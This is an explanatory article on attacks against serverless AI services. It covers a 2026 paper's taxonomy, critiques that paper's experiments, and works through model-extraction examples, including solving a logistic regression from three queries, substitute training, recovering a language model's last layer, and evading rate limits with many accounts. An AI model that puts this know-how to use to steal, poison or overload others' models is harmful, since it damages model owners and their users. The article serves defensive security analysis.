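# Attacks on serverless AI systems: a taxonomy by attack surface, adversary access and impact

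## What is a serverless AI service?

A serverless AI service is a machine-learning model that people use over a network and that runs on computing resources a cloud provider starts, scales and bills on demand. The provider owns and maintains the servers. The company offering the model doesn't rent a particular machine, and in the simplest case it pays for computing only while the model is in use. These services are usually built from functions, which are pieces of the company's code that the provider's platform runs when an event triggers them.

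A serverless AI service has two sets of security problems. An outsider may copy a model by studying its answers, or fool it with a doctored input, whatever kind of machine it runs on. Running the model on cloud functions adds risks from shared hardware, broad permissions and code written by strangers. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) puts both sets into one taxonomy, a table that lists the part of the system each attack acts on, the access the adversary needs and the resulting harm. Reading the table takes some knowledge of how the parts of the system fit together. A small image classifier has nearly all of these parts, so it can serve as an example.

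### One photograph, two ways in

Suppose a car insurer trains a model to classify photographs of cars as "no damage", "scratch", "dent" or "write-off". The insurer builds its service on Lambda, the function platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It keeps the trained model as a 100 MB file in a bucket (a folder-like store in Amazon's S3 storage service) and writes a short function in Python. The insurer's phone app sends photographs to the function's web address, called an endpoint.

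A claimant photographs a dented door and sends the picture through the insurer's app. The request is an event, the general term for anything that triggers a function. According to AWS's *Running code with Lambda*, Lambda receives the event, and the runtime (the software that executes the Python code) converts it into a form the code can use and passes it to the handler, the part of the function that runs once per event. The insurer's handler resizes the picture, runs the model and returns a probability for each class: perhaps 0.81 for "dent", 0.14 for "scratch", 0.04 for "write-off" and 0.01 for "no damage". The app displays only the most likely class, but anyone who calls the endpoint directly sees all four probabilities.

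AWS's *Lambda quotas* gives 6 MB as the maximum size of an ordinary web request to a function, and a detailed photograph can exceed that. The insurer's partner garages therefore upload their pictures to a storage bucket instead, and each new file triggers the same function. The event contains the file's name and location but not the picture, so the function has to fetch the picture itself. It then writes its result to a database because no caller is waiting for a reply.

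### Cold starts, warm starts and large models

The function runs inside an execution environment. On Lambda, each environment has its own Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine with a separate kernel, memory and file system. If no environment is idle when a photograph arrives, Lambda has to create one while the caller waits, a delay called a cold start. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda downloads the code, starts the environment and runs any initialisation code the developer placed outside the handler. The insurer's initialisation code imports a machine-learning library, copies the model file from its bucket to the environment's temporary disk, and loads the model into memory. The handler starts processing the photograph after this code finishes.

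Afterwards Lambda freezes the environment and keeps it for a time. The next photograph may get a warm start, in which Lambda thaws the environment and the handler runs immediately because the model is still in memory. AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* gives downloading machine-learning models as an example of a resource-intensive transfer that need not be repeated for every call when the environment is reused. Reuse also raises a security question, because anything else an earlier call left in memory or on the temporary disk is still there.

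Large models make cold starts slow mainly because the function has to download the model file. AWS allows each environment 625 megabits per second by default. At that rate, the insurer's 100 MB model takes about 1.3 seconds to download and a 5 GB model takes 64 seconds. AWS can raise the rate to as much as 3,000 megabits per second for functions with the most memory, but the 5 GB model still takes 13 seconds. These are minimum times, since the function must also load the file into memory and start its libraries. Lambda gives an ordinary function ten seconds to initialise, which is enough to download about 780 MB at the default rate if the function does nothing else. A function that takes longer must start initialising again when the first call comes.

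Developers can instead package the model with the code, subject to size limits. A zipped function and its libraries can total at most 250 MB when unpacked, while a container image can be up to 10 GB.

Pathade and colleagues timed image classifiers, language models and recommendation systems on three platforms. They report 3.2 seconds for a cold call and 0.3 for a warm one on AWS Lambda, 4.1 and 0.4 on Microsoft's Azure Functions, and 3.8 and 0.5 on Google Cloud Functions. AWS gives a range of under 100 milliseconds to over a second for cold calls to functions in general, so the longer times are to be expected for functions that contain a model. Oddly, they describe the gap between cold and warm calls as consistent across model sizes, although two of their test models, ResNet-50 and BERT, differ about fourfold in size in their common versions. If a function fetched these models from storage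 at the default rate, their cold-call times should differ by several seconds. The reported timings are therefore more reliable as a rough guide to scale than as a prediction for any one model.

### Scaling and the bill

An ordinary Lambda environment handles one request at a time, so Lambda needs more environments to handle more simultaneous requests. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* gives an example of ten requests in quick succession. No environment is free when each of the first five arrives, so Lambda creates five. Requests six to eight reuse environments that have just finished earlier requests. No environment is free for the ninth, so Lambda creates a sixth, and the tenth reuses an existing one.

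The number of environments in use at any moment, which AWS calls concurrency, follows from a simple product:

concurrency = requests per second × seconds per request

If a hailstorm brings the insurer 100 photographs a second, the service needs 30 environments at the warm time of 0.3 seconds from Pathade and colleagues. It would need 320 if every call took the cold time of 3.2 seconds. A burst that arrives when few environments are warm therefore takes longer to process and needs far more capacity, at least until the new environments have loaded their models.

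This happens without any action by the insurer. According to AWS, a function can grow by 1,000 concurrent executions every ten seconds, and it shrinks to zero when idle. By default, all functions in one account share a limit of 1,000 concurrent executions within a geographic region, though new accounts start lower. Above the limit, Lambda rejects direct requests with an error, while S3 may keep retrying events from uploaded files for 24 hours. A customer can reserve part of the limit for one function, which both guarantees and caps that function's capacity. For an extra charge, AWS will keep a chosen number of environments initialised in advance, which removes most cold starts.

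AWS charges for each request and for running time multiplied by memory. Since August 2025, it has billed initialisation time in every configuration. The insurer pays the same rate whether a claimant or an attacker submits the photograph.

### Permissions and the division of duties

The function's execution role is the set of cloud permissions it holds while it runs. The insurer's function needs to read the model and upload buckets and write to the results database. It does not need to write to the model bucket, and if it had that permission, an intruder who gained control of the function could replace the model. The role's credentials are present inside the execution environment, so a library that the function imports can use them just as the insurer's own code can. A separate setting controls who may call the endpoint, and restricting either the role or endpoint access does not correct excessive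 permissions in the other.

AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for securing the buildings, physical machines, virtualisation, operating system and application platform, and makes the customer responsible for its own code and permissions. The insurer is therefore responsible if its handler fails on a malformed image, if someone has hidden malicious code in an imported library, or if the execution role has more permissions than the handler needs.

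The provider is responsible for keeping customers separate. AWS never reuses an environment for a different customer or function version, and it scrubs memory before assigning it to an environment. However, tenants who do not trust one another still share physical machines, as Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*.

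By default, AWS separates functions from each other but does not separate the insurer's claimants within a function, so an environment that has just classified one person's photograph may take another's next. For applications where that is unacceptable, AWS's *Tenant isolation* describes an optional mode that never reuses an environment across the separate users or organisations an application serves. In Lambda Web Functions, a newer variant for web applications, one environment can serve up to 128 requests at once, so several claimants' pictures may be in the same memory at the same time.

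### Own function, inference endpoint or hosted model

The insurer's classifier is a customer's own function with a model inside. The customer chooses the code, the libraries, the model file, the memory size and the permissions, so this form gives it the most control and the most opportunities for mistakes. It suits small models, because an ordinary Lambda function has at most 10,240 MB of memory and gets processor power in proportion to its memory. AWS can also run functions on dedicated machines in the customer's own account, with access to specialised hardware, but the customer then pays for the machines, which makes the arrangement more like conventional renting.

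To create an on-demand inference endpoint, a customer starts with a model instead of code. The customer gives the provider a model file, chooses a type of machine, often one with a graphics processor (GPU), and receives an address where users can send requests. The provider starts the machines and usually supplies the serving software that passes requests to the model. The customer decides which model runs, how far the service may scale and who may call it, but has much less control over the code between the network and the model unless it supplies its own container.

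GPU endpoints exist because large language models are too big to fit in a serverless function. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which is 1,400 times the size of the insurer's file. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), reports that cold starts for such models last from tens of seconds to minutes, because the weights have to cross the network and then the connection from the host machine to the GPU. An operator who cannot accept that delay has good reason to keep a machine running and pay for it while it is idle.

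With a hosted model billed by the token, the provider supplies and runs the model. The customer sends requests and pays for each token, a word or fragment of a word, in the input and output. On Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, Amazon's own model Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs about a third of a cent. The customer controls what it sends, who holds its access keys and what its application does with the answers. It cannot inspect the machines or the serving software, and the provider manages any cold starts.

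| | Own function | Inference endpoint | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the model | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Who supplies the code around it | Customer | Usually the provider | Provider, apart from the customer's application |
| Customer's choice of machine | Mainly memory size | Machine type, often with a GPU | None |
| Access settings in the customer's hands | Who may call the function, and what it may do | Who may call the endpoint, and which stored files it may read | Who holds the access keys |
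| Usual basis of the bill | Requests and running time | Machine time | Tokens |

The form of service depends on how the model is deployed, not on the model itself. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), customers can use Ergo on Bedrock, run it on their own servers or adjust it in SageMaker AI, Amazon's machine-learning service. They have these options because Amazon has published the model's weights, which attackers can also download. A service can also combine forms. For example, a customer's function may clean up a user's question, send it to a hosted model and store the reply. The customer then has the same concerns about libraries and execution roles as the insurer, even though the model belongs to someone else.

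Pathade and colleagues ran their experiments on customers' own functions, with 512 MB to 2 GB of memory, so their measurements apply most directly to services like the insurer's. They apply to GPU endpoints and hosted models only by analogy, and the analogy is weak for anything that depends on how environments start and stop.

### What an attack can damage

Security engineers sort harm by three properties, which the taxonomy's impact column also uses. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it. The insurer loses it when a stranger sees a claimant's photographs. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct. It fails if someone swaps the model file for one that labels a write-off "no damage". Availability means that the service stays usable. It is lost if a flood of junk requests uses up the account's concurrency and claimants get errors on the day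 of the hailstorm.

One breach can help an attacker cause another. In a scenario that Pathade and colleagues describe, an attacker breaches confidentiality by querying an image classifier's endpoint to copy the model, then uses the copy to work out in private which altered pictures will fool the original.

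## How does the taxonomy classify an attack?

In the taxonomy by Pathade and colleagues, each attack has its own table row with five entries: the attack surface, the name of the attack, the access the adversary needs, the target and the impact. An attacker who copies the insurer's model and then uses the copy to design misleading pictures has carried out two attacks, which go in separate rows. The attack surface is the part of the system on which the attack acts. The target is a narrower label, such as "model parameters" or "build process", and usually follows from the attack's name, so classifying an attack mainly requires identifying its surface, access and impact.

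### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

An adversary with black-box access can only use the service from outside. They send inputs to the endpoint, or through another kind of event, and observe the predictions, error messages and response times. They know nothing about the model's internals, the function's code or the underlying machines. Every claimant with the insurer's app has this level of access. Pathade and colleagues consider it the most common starting point for attacks on models offered over a network.

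With gray-box access, the adversary also has partial knowledge of the system. They may know the machine-learning framework, the model's approximate architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers) or the kind of data it learned from. They may also have a similar model to practise on. Adversaries get this knowledge from open-source code, leaked documents and public models. If the insurer's engineers mention in a conference talk that they adapted ResNet-50, a widely used public image model, anyone who hears the talk has gray-box access.

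White-box access means complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and training data and of the function's code, and possibly of the cloud configuration. Pathade and colleagues have in mind insiders, intruders in a company's development systems, and attackers who insert malicious code into software during development.

These definitions of access mostly describe what the adversary knows. A former employee who remembers everything about the insurer's model and code has white-box access, even if they no longer have a password and can do no more to the running service than a claimant can. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately. Pathade and colleagues say they follow it, and they separately list knowledge of the model's training, of how the service handles requests, and of how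 the cloud platform behaves, but their table has no column for these. Knowledge of the platform matters a good deal for attacks on cold starts, and an outsider can get much of it from AWS's public documentation.

Pathade and colleagues also draw on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Its *AI Model Inference API Access* category covers legitimate use of the interface through which a model answers queries, which is close to black-box access. Its *Full AI Model Access* category covers what MITRE calls "white-box" access, meaning complete knowledge of a model's architecture, its parameters and the classes it can assign. The taxonomy's definition of white-box access also requires knowledge of the training data and the code of the function that calls the model, so downloading the published weights of Amazon's Ergo gives someone white-box access in MITRE's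 sense but not in the taxonomy's.

Access can change during an attack, as MITRE's *AI Model Access* points out. The attacker who copies the insurer's classifier has black-box access to the original but full access to the copy. The table gives each attack only one level, which is best read as the access the attacker needs at the start.

### The fourteen attacks

Some of the terms in the table come from cloud engineering. Identity and access management (IAM) is a cloud's system of permissions, including execution roles. A container registry stores container images online for developers to download. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically tests, packages and deploys a company's code.

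| Surface | Attack | What the attacker does | Access | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Cold-start timing analysis | Times replies to tell cold starts from warm ones, and so learns when other people use the service | Black-box | Confidentiality |
| Function | Resource exhaustion | Sends so many requests at once that genuine users face delays or errors | Black-box | Availability |
| Function | Data leakage through container reuse | Reads what an earlier call left in memory or on the temporary disk | White-box | Confidentiality |
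| Function | Dependency poisoning | Gets a malicious library into the function | Gray-box | Integrity |
| Model | Extraction through the endpoint | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | Black-box | Confidentiality |
| Model | Adversarial inputs | Alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong | Black-box | Integrity |
| Model | Training data poisoning | Corrupts the examples from which the model learns | White-box | Integrity |
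| Model | Membership inference | Works out whether the training data included a particular record | Black-box | Privacy |
| Infrastructure | IAM privilege escalation | Uses a function's permissions to reach other resources or take on a more powerful role | Gray-box | Integrity |
| Infrastructure | Event injection | Sends a crafted event that makes the function do something its developer did not intend | Black-box | Integrity |
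| Infrastructure | Cross-tenant side channel | Observes shared hardware to learn about another customer's code or data | White-box | Confidentiality |
| Supply chain | Poisoned pre-trained model | Publishes a model with hidden malicious behaviour for others to download | Not applicable | Integrity |
| Supply chain | Container registry compromise | Plants a malicious image, or a malicious part of a popular image, in a registry | Not applicable | Integrity |
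| Supply chain | CI/CD pipeline injection | Inserts code into the process that builds and deploys the function | White-box | Integrity |

The table has four rows each for the function and the model, and three each for infrastructure and the supply chain. The paper's abstract lists a fifth attack surface, IAM complexity. The table has no separate category for it because privilege escalation, the only attack on permissions in the table, is listed under infrastructure.

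Six of the 14 attacks need only black-box access, two need gray-box and four need white-box. Pathade and colleagues mark the remaining two "N/A", presumably because someone who publishes a poisoned model or container image waits for victims to download it and doesn't need access to a particular service.

The table lists eight attacks whose impact is on integrity, four on confidentiality, one on availability and one on privacy. Pathade and colleagues add privacy to the usual three properties to cover attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data or that reconstruct the record. The six black-box attacks cover all four impacts, so an attacker with no inside knowledge can cause every kind of harm in the table.

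The number of rows for a kind of harm is a poor guide to how common or serious it is. Availability has only one row, resource exhaustion, because that category covers every way of overloading a service. The body of the paper also describes a tenant who slows down neighbours on a shared machine, and listing that attack separately would have given availability two rows.

### Classifying a copied model

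Suppose a rival insurer wants the damage classifier without the expense of training one. It sends 15,000 photographs of cars to the endpoint, records the four probabilities returned for each, and trains its own model to reproduce them. At 0.3 seconds per warm call, the queries take 75 minutes even if the rival sends them one at a time. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the same procedure, in which the victim model's outputs serve as labels for training a separate model.

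The surface is the part of the system that gives the rival what it wants. Here it is the model, because everything the rival learns comes from the model's responses to pictures. The function runs normally throughout, nobody has tampered with its libraries, and its execution role plays no part. The access is black-box because the rival needs only the endpoint and its replies. The impact is on confidentiality, since the insurer loses exclusive possession of something valuable while its service still gives claimants correct answers.

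These three entries match extraction through the endpoint. The table lists the target of this attack as "model parameters", which is imprecise because the rival ends up with a model that behaves like the insurer's but may have quite different parameters, or even a different architecture.

If the rival then alters a photograph of a scratched door until its copy of the classifier labels it "write-off", and submits the altered photograph as a claim, this second attack belongs in the row for adversarial inputs. The surface is still the model and the rival still has black-box access to the insurer's service, but the impact is now on integrity because the insurer's own classifier gives a wrong answer.

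Pathade and colleagues describe a denial-of-wallet attack, which is harder to classify because it has no row of its own in the taxonomy. An attacker floods an endpoint with inputs that take the model unusually long to process. The platform scales up to handle the load, so the victim's bill soars, and genuine users get slower service. They treat running up costs as an attack on availability, so resource exhaustion is the nearest match. However, a service that scales well enough could stay available to everyone and still leave its owner with a ruinous bill.

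In another of their scenarios, a Python library with a hidden backdoor sends users' requests and the model's outputs to the attacker. The backdoor persists between calls because the platform reuses the environment. This attack most obviously fits the table's row for dependency poisoning, but that row lists the impact as integrity, whereas the attacker here is after confidential data.

### Experiments on functions and models

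Pathade and colleagues tested many of these attacks on the same three platforms where they timed cold starts, with identical services on each. They used two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2), two language models (BERT and its compressed version, DistilBERT) and a recommendation system based on matrix factorisation, a method that predicts what one user will like from the choices of others. Each function call had a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or an error range for any attack.

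The timing results are the easiest to believe, because the gap of roughly three seconds between cold and warm calls is much larger than ordinary network delay. An outsider could probably recognise a cold start from a single reply. Pathade and colleagues also claim that timing revealed the model's complexity and features of the input, but they give no measurements for this. If the gap is as consistent as they say, it can't help an attacker tell one model from another. Warm response times might, but the paper doesn't break them down by model.

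The resource exhaustion result is more surprising. For functions with models larger than 500 MB, Pathade and colleagues report "a denial-of-service effect with as few as 50 concurrent requests". Lambda's default limit is 20 times higher, at 1,000 concurrent executions. Slow loading doesn't obviously explain the disruption either, since a 500 MB model takes about 6.4 seconds to download at Lambda's default rate and the shortest time limit was 30 seconds. The test account may have had one of the lower limits AWS sets for new customers, or the effect may have occurred on another platform. The paper doesn't identify the platform or the limit, or define the effect, which could be anything from slower replies to outright failure.

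To test container reuse, the team searched global variables and the temporary disk for data left by earlier calls. They recovered user-submitted images and text, the model's predictions, and user identifiers. They also planted code in the Python module cache, where the runtime keeps libraries it has already loaded, and the code stayed active for as long as the environment existed. Both findings fit the way Lambda reuses environments. Pathade and colleagues add that such leaks could occur between tenants, but they don't report recovering another customer's data, and AWS says it never passes an environment from one customer to another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the insurer's claimants are at risk from one another than that the insurer is at risk from other AWS customers.

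To test dependency poisoning, the authors published packages with names close to those of real machine-learning libraries and observed "high installation rates in test environments". They don't give the rates, and installations in a test environment can't show how often working developers would install the wrong package. Their scan of 150 public repositories of serverless machine-learning code is more informative. It found that 68% had at least one known vulnerability, 42% had outdated versions of machine-learning frameworks, and 23% had a library with a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code remotely. However, a vulnerable library is dangerous only if an attacker can reach the faulty code through the serverless function, and this kind of scan doesn't usually establish that.

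In the paper's extraction experiment, copies of the image classifiers reached an "accuracy match" with the originals of 83% after 8,000 queries, 91% after 15,000 and 96% after 25,000. If the match is the share of pictures to which the copy and the original give the same label, the rival insurer's copy, made with 15,000 queries, would disagree with the insurer's classifier on about one photograph in eleven.

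Those percentages depend on the pictures used for the comparison, which Pathade and colleagues don't describe. If the insurer's model labels 80% of photographs "dent", a worthless copy that always answers "dent" agrees with it 80% of the time. They also found that an attacker who sees probabilities needs 2.3 times fewer queries than one who sees only the winning label, but they don't say which kind of attacker the three figures above describe. If the 15,000 queries returned only labels, an attacker who sees probabilities would need about 6,500.

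In the paper's tests, altered inputs designed on a copied model fooled the original model 78% of the time. In other tests, targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, succeeded in 94% of attempts on image classifiers, 87% on text classifiers and 79% on recommendation systems. A success rate for such attacks means little unless we know how much the attacker may change the input. With no limit, an attacker could get a picture of a scratched door labelled "write-off" by replacing it with a picture of a wreck. The paper calls the changes imperceptible but gives no numerical limit.

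### Experiments on infrastructure and the supply chain

Pathade and colleagues also placed functions alongside a victim's function and tried to learn about it through side channels such as processor cache timing. They report detecting which models were running, inferring details such as the number of layers, and recovering part of the information the model was processing. In a separate test, functions that used a lot of resources increased a neighbouring function's response time 4.7-fold.

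These results all require the attacker's function to run on the same physical machine as the victim's (co-location). The cloud platform chooses the machine, and an ordinary customer can't ask to share one with a particular victim. The paper gives no method for achieving or confirming co-location, so a reader can't rule out other causes of the slowdown, such as test functions in one account competing for that account's limit.

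The slowdown is unlikely to make calls time out, although the authors warn that it could. By their own figures, a warm Lambda call would go from 0.3 seconds to about 1.4, and a cold call from 3.2 to about 15. Azure's cold calls, the slowest in the study, would take about 19 seconds, and the shortest time limit is 30.

In the privilege-escalation test, the researchers started with a function that had minimal permissions and tried to obtain a series of more powerful roles. They reached administrative access in 23% of test environments. The paper omits the number of environments and who configured them. If the researchers did, the percentage reflects their choices rather than the state of real cloud accounts.

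They audited the supply chain rather than attacking it. In public model collections, 7% of models had no way to check that a file was intact, 12% lacked proper version pinning (a setting that stops software from silently fetching a newer release), and 3% contained suspicious code for processing the model's output. Among container images related to machine learning, 17% had no digital signature, 31% contained outdated libraries with known vulnerabilities, and 8% had unnecessarily broad permissions. These figures measure how often publishers neglect precautions, not how many of the models or images were malicious, and the paper gives no sample sizes.

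The paper includes no experiments or audits that test how four of the attacks in the table work in a serverless service: training data poisoning, membership inference, event injection and CI/CD pipeline injection. Earlier research covers several of them.

### How many functions have excessive permissions?

Pathade and colleagues audited functions in public repositories and found that 72% had more permissions than they needed. Some 34% had full access to storage services, and 19% had administrative access to databases. The paper doesn't state how many functions they examined or how they decided which permissions a function needed.

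*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 Lambda applications from public code repositories, containing 1,293 functions in total. The study used a program that reads a function's code, lists every request the function makes to another cloud service and looks up the permission each request requires. The program then compares those permissions with the ones the developer granted. By this measure, 376 applications (47.7%) had excess permissions.

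The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because one is a share of applications and the other a share of functions, and an application can contain many functions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's method is also lenient in places. For example, if a function uses a storage service, the program may accept another permission for that service without finding a request that requires it, in case the analysis has missed one. They report that only 26.1% of applications had permissions closely matching their needs, so a stricter threshold might well have produced a figure nearer to 72%.

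*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a higher estimate from the security company Check Point, that 98% of functions have excessive permissions and 16% pose a critical risk. Estimates ranging from 47.7% to 98% support the claim that excessive permissions are common, but none is a dependable rate for serverless AI services. Neither the 47.7% nor the 98% figure is specific to functions that run a model.

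Yeboah-Duako and Datta limited their study to AWS because the deployment tool they studied lets developers write a function's AWS permissions into the same repository as its code. On Azure and Google Cloud, developers usually assign permissions separately. Pathade and colleagues include Azure's storage service in their audit of public repositories. They may have found its permissions in separate configuration templates, but they don't explain how they did it.

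### Serverless AI Shield

The paper also proposes a defence, Serverless AI Shield, which works at three stages. Before deployment, it scans libraries for known vulnerabilities, checks the model file and container image for tampering, and generates an execution role with only the permissions the code appears to need. While the service runs, a wrapper around the handler inspects each request, limits suspicious callers, and clears memory and temporary files between calls. Afterwards, it analyses the record of requests for patterns that suggest someone is copying the model, and can block a caller or restore an earlier version of the function.

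Pathade and colleagues claim that the defence detects 94.2% of known attack patterns and adds 8.7% to response time. On a warm Lambda call of 0.3 seconds, it adds 26 milliseconds, too little for a claimant to notice. Cold starts take 12.3% longer, which adds about 0.4 seconds on Lambda, and running costs rise by 11.4%.

The detection rates for individual attacks range from 88.5% for interference between tenants to 98.2% for vulnerable libraries. The paper also reports rates of 89.4% for training data poisoning, 93.6% for event injection and 91.6% for attacks on the CI/CD pipeline, but it describes no experiments using those attacks. The figure for interference between tenants is also hard to explain, because software inside the insurer's function can erase the insurer's own leftover data but cannot control what another customer's code does with a shared processor.

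False alarms may be a bigger problem than the paper suggests. It reports a false positive rate of 2.3% and describes it as low. One of its case studies is an unnamed financial institution that processes about 12,000 transactions a minute. If the rate applies to individual requests, the institution would get about 276 false alarms a minute. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the defence would catch roughly one a minute, and the security team would have to find it among the false alarms.

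The same institution reportedly blocked attempts to copy its model within 50 queries. A patient attacker could keep each account to 50 queries and still send 15,000 by opening 300 accounts. Pathade and colleagues acknowledge that slow extraction from many sources can escape detection.

They also compare the defence with three commercial products, which detected between 68.4% and 77.3% of attacks, but they call the products Vendors A, B and C, so nobody can repeat the comparison. They say that 87% of the 15 organisations in a trial integrated the defence successfully, which matches 13 out of 15. They also say that 78% automated it fully and 94% reported better visibility of their security, but no whole number out of 15 gives either percentage. They may have used another denominator for these figures, but they don't mention one.

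Other researchers would need the authors' software to settle most of these questions. The paper announces an open-source toolkit with attack generators, security scanners and scripts for measuring performance, but gives no link to it. Pathade and colleagues submitted the paper as a preprint on 15 January 2026. As of October 2026, there appears to be no later version, peer-reviewed publication or independent replication.

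## What can an outsider learn from the public endpoint?

An outsider who can only send requests to a serverless AI service may still be able to copy its model (extraction through the endpoint), find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), or work out when other people use the service (cold-start timing analysis). The first two attacks work against a model on any kind of machine, but cold-start timing analysis is possible only because serverless platforms shut down idle environments.

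### Recovering a simple model exactly

Some models are so simple that an attacker can recover them with school algebra. Suppose the insurer has a second model, which estimates the probability p that a car is a write-off from its age in years (x₁) and its damaged area in square metres (x₂). The model is a logistic regression, so the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), is a weighted sum of the inputs:

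ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The insurer keeps b, w₁ and w₂ secret. A rival describes three cars to the endpoint and converts each returned probability into log-odds.

| Age | Damaged area | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2 | b + 5w₁ = −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b + 10w₁ = −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7311 | 1 | b + 5w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 |

Subtracting the top equation from the middle one gives 5w₁ = 1, so w₁ is 0.2. Subtracting it from the bottom one gives 2w₂ = 3, so w₂ is 1.5, and b must then be −3. The rival now has the insurer's model and never needs to query it again. This works only if the three points do not lie on a straight line. For example, the rival could not work out w₂ from three undamaged cars of different ages.

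Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They used 650 and 1,485 queries to recover two logistic regressions hosted on Amazon's machine-learning service. Those models had many more than two features, and each extra feature adds an unknown.

Rounding the probabilities gives such a model only limited protection. With two decimal places (0.12, 0.27 and 0.73), the rival calculates w₁ as 0.20, w₂ as 1.49 and b as −2.99. With one decimal place, the estimates worsen to 0.27, 1.52 and −3.55, but the rival can improve them by asking about more cars.

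Hiding the probabilities has a bigger effect. If the endpoint returns only "write-off" or "repairable", depending on whether p exceeds 0.5, the answer for a five-year-old car changes at 1.33 square metres of damage. The rival can query 0 and 2 square metres, then keep halving the gap to find this switching point to within 0.002 square metres after ten more queries. Doing the same for ten-year-old cars gives another switching point, and a line through the two points separates the write-offs from the repairable cars. The rival can therefore copy every decision the model makes with about two dozen queries. It can't recover the weights from these labels, because doubling b, w₁ and w₂ would change the probabilities but leave every label the same.

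### Why neural networks need a substitute

The rival has no realistic way to recover the parameters of the insurer's photograph classifier by solving equations. The classifier's 100 MB file holds about 25 million parameters if each takes four bytes. Each reply contains four probabilities that add up to one, so it supplies only three independent numbers, and the rival would need more than eight million replies to have as many equations as unknowns. The equations would also be non-linear and have many solutions, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing the classifier's output.

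The rival trains a substitute instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, describe this as a minimisation problem. If M is the original model, M′ the substitute and x₁ to x_N the rival's photographs, training adjusts M′ to make this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(M′(x₁), M(x₁)) + … + ℓ(M′(x_N), M(x_N))

Here ℓ is a loss function, which increases as the two models' outputs diverge. The rival can save effort by starting from a public image model that already recognises cars.

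The rival learns more from each query when the endpoint returns probabilities. A reply of 0.51 for "dent" and 0.49 for "write-off" shows that the photograph is close to the boundary between the classes, whereas the label "dent" alone could also describe an obvious case. Without probabilities the rival needs more photographs, as Pathade and colleagues found, but the attack still works.

A rival can also use earlier replies to choose which photograph to send next. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey from the same group, notes that this reduces the number of queries. The survey measures the result by fidelity, or how closely the substitute's behaviour matches the original's. A copy can have high fidelity and still be wrong about cars if it repeats the original's mistakes.

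*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) shows how to use linear algebra to attack a language model's last layer, which turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 50,000 or more tokens, but if h is 1,024, all the lists of scores lie in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 lists can find h by counting the independent directions among them, and can also recover the last layer's weights up to an unknown linear transformation. The researchers did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the interface features that had made the scores recoverable, which removed a combination of options that some developers might have wanted.

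### Defences, and the part serverless hosting plays

The owner of a model can make its answers less informative by hiding, rounding or adding noise to the probabilities. In their survey of distributed environments, Zhao and colleagues formalise the problem as maximising the substitute's error while keeping the change to legitimate answers below some limit. For the insurer, hiding the probabilities is the simplest option and a good one. Its app displays only the most likely class, so claimants would not notice if the endpoint stopped returning probabilities. If the insurer's staff used them to pick out doubtful cases for human review, however, hiding them would make those cases harder to find.

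The owner can also limit how many queries each caller may send and look for suspicious patterns. Low limits inconvenience partner garages with many cars, and a rival can get around them by opening more accounts.

Serverless hosting can make extraction much faster, though it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. The 15,000 queries that take 75 minutes one at a time would take about seven seconds if the rival sent 1,000 at once, because the platform would start 1,000 environments and each would process 15 photographs. That would use up the account's default limit, so claimants would get errors. Sending 50 at once would take about a minute and a half and attract less attention.

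Automatic scaling also complicates monitoring. A counter in one environment's memory misses requests sent to other environments, so the insurer has to count requests at the gateway or in a shared database, which adds some delay and expense. Apart from speed and the difficulty of counting requests, extraction is an inherited risk.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. When a competitor distills a hosted language model without permission, the method resembles the rival insurer's, except that the competitor trains on text instead of class probabilities. The competitor usually wants to improve specific abilities in its own model, such as coding or reasoning, rather than copy the whole model.

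In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently an attempt to reproduce its Gemini models' reasoning in languages other than English. The same month, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

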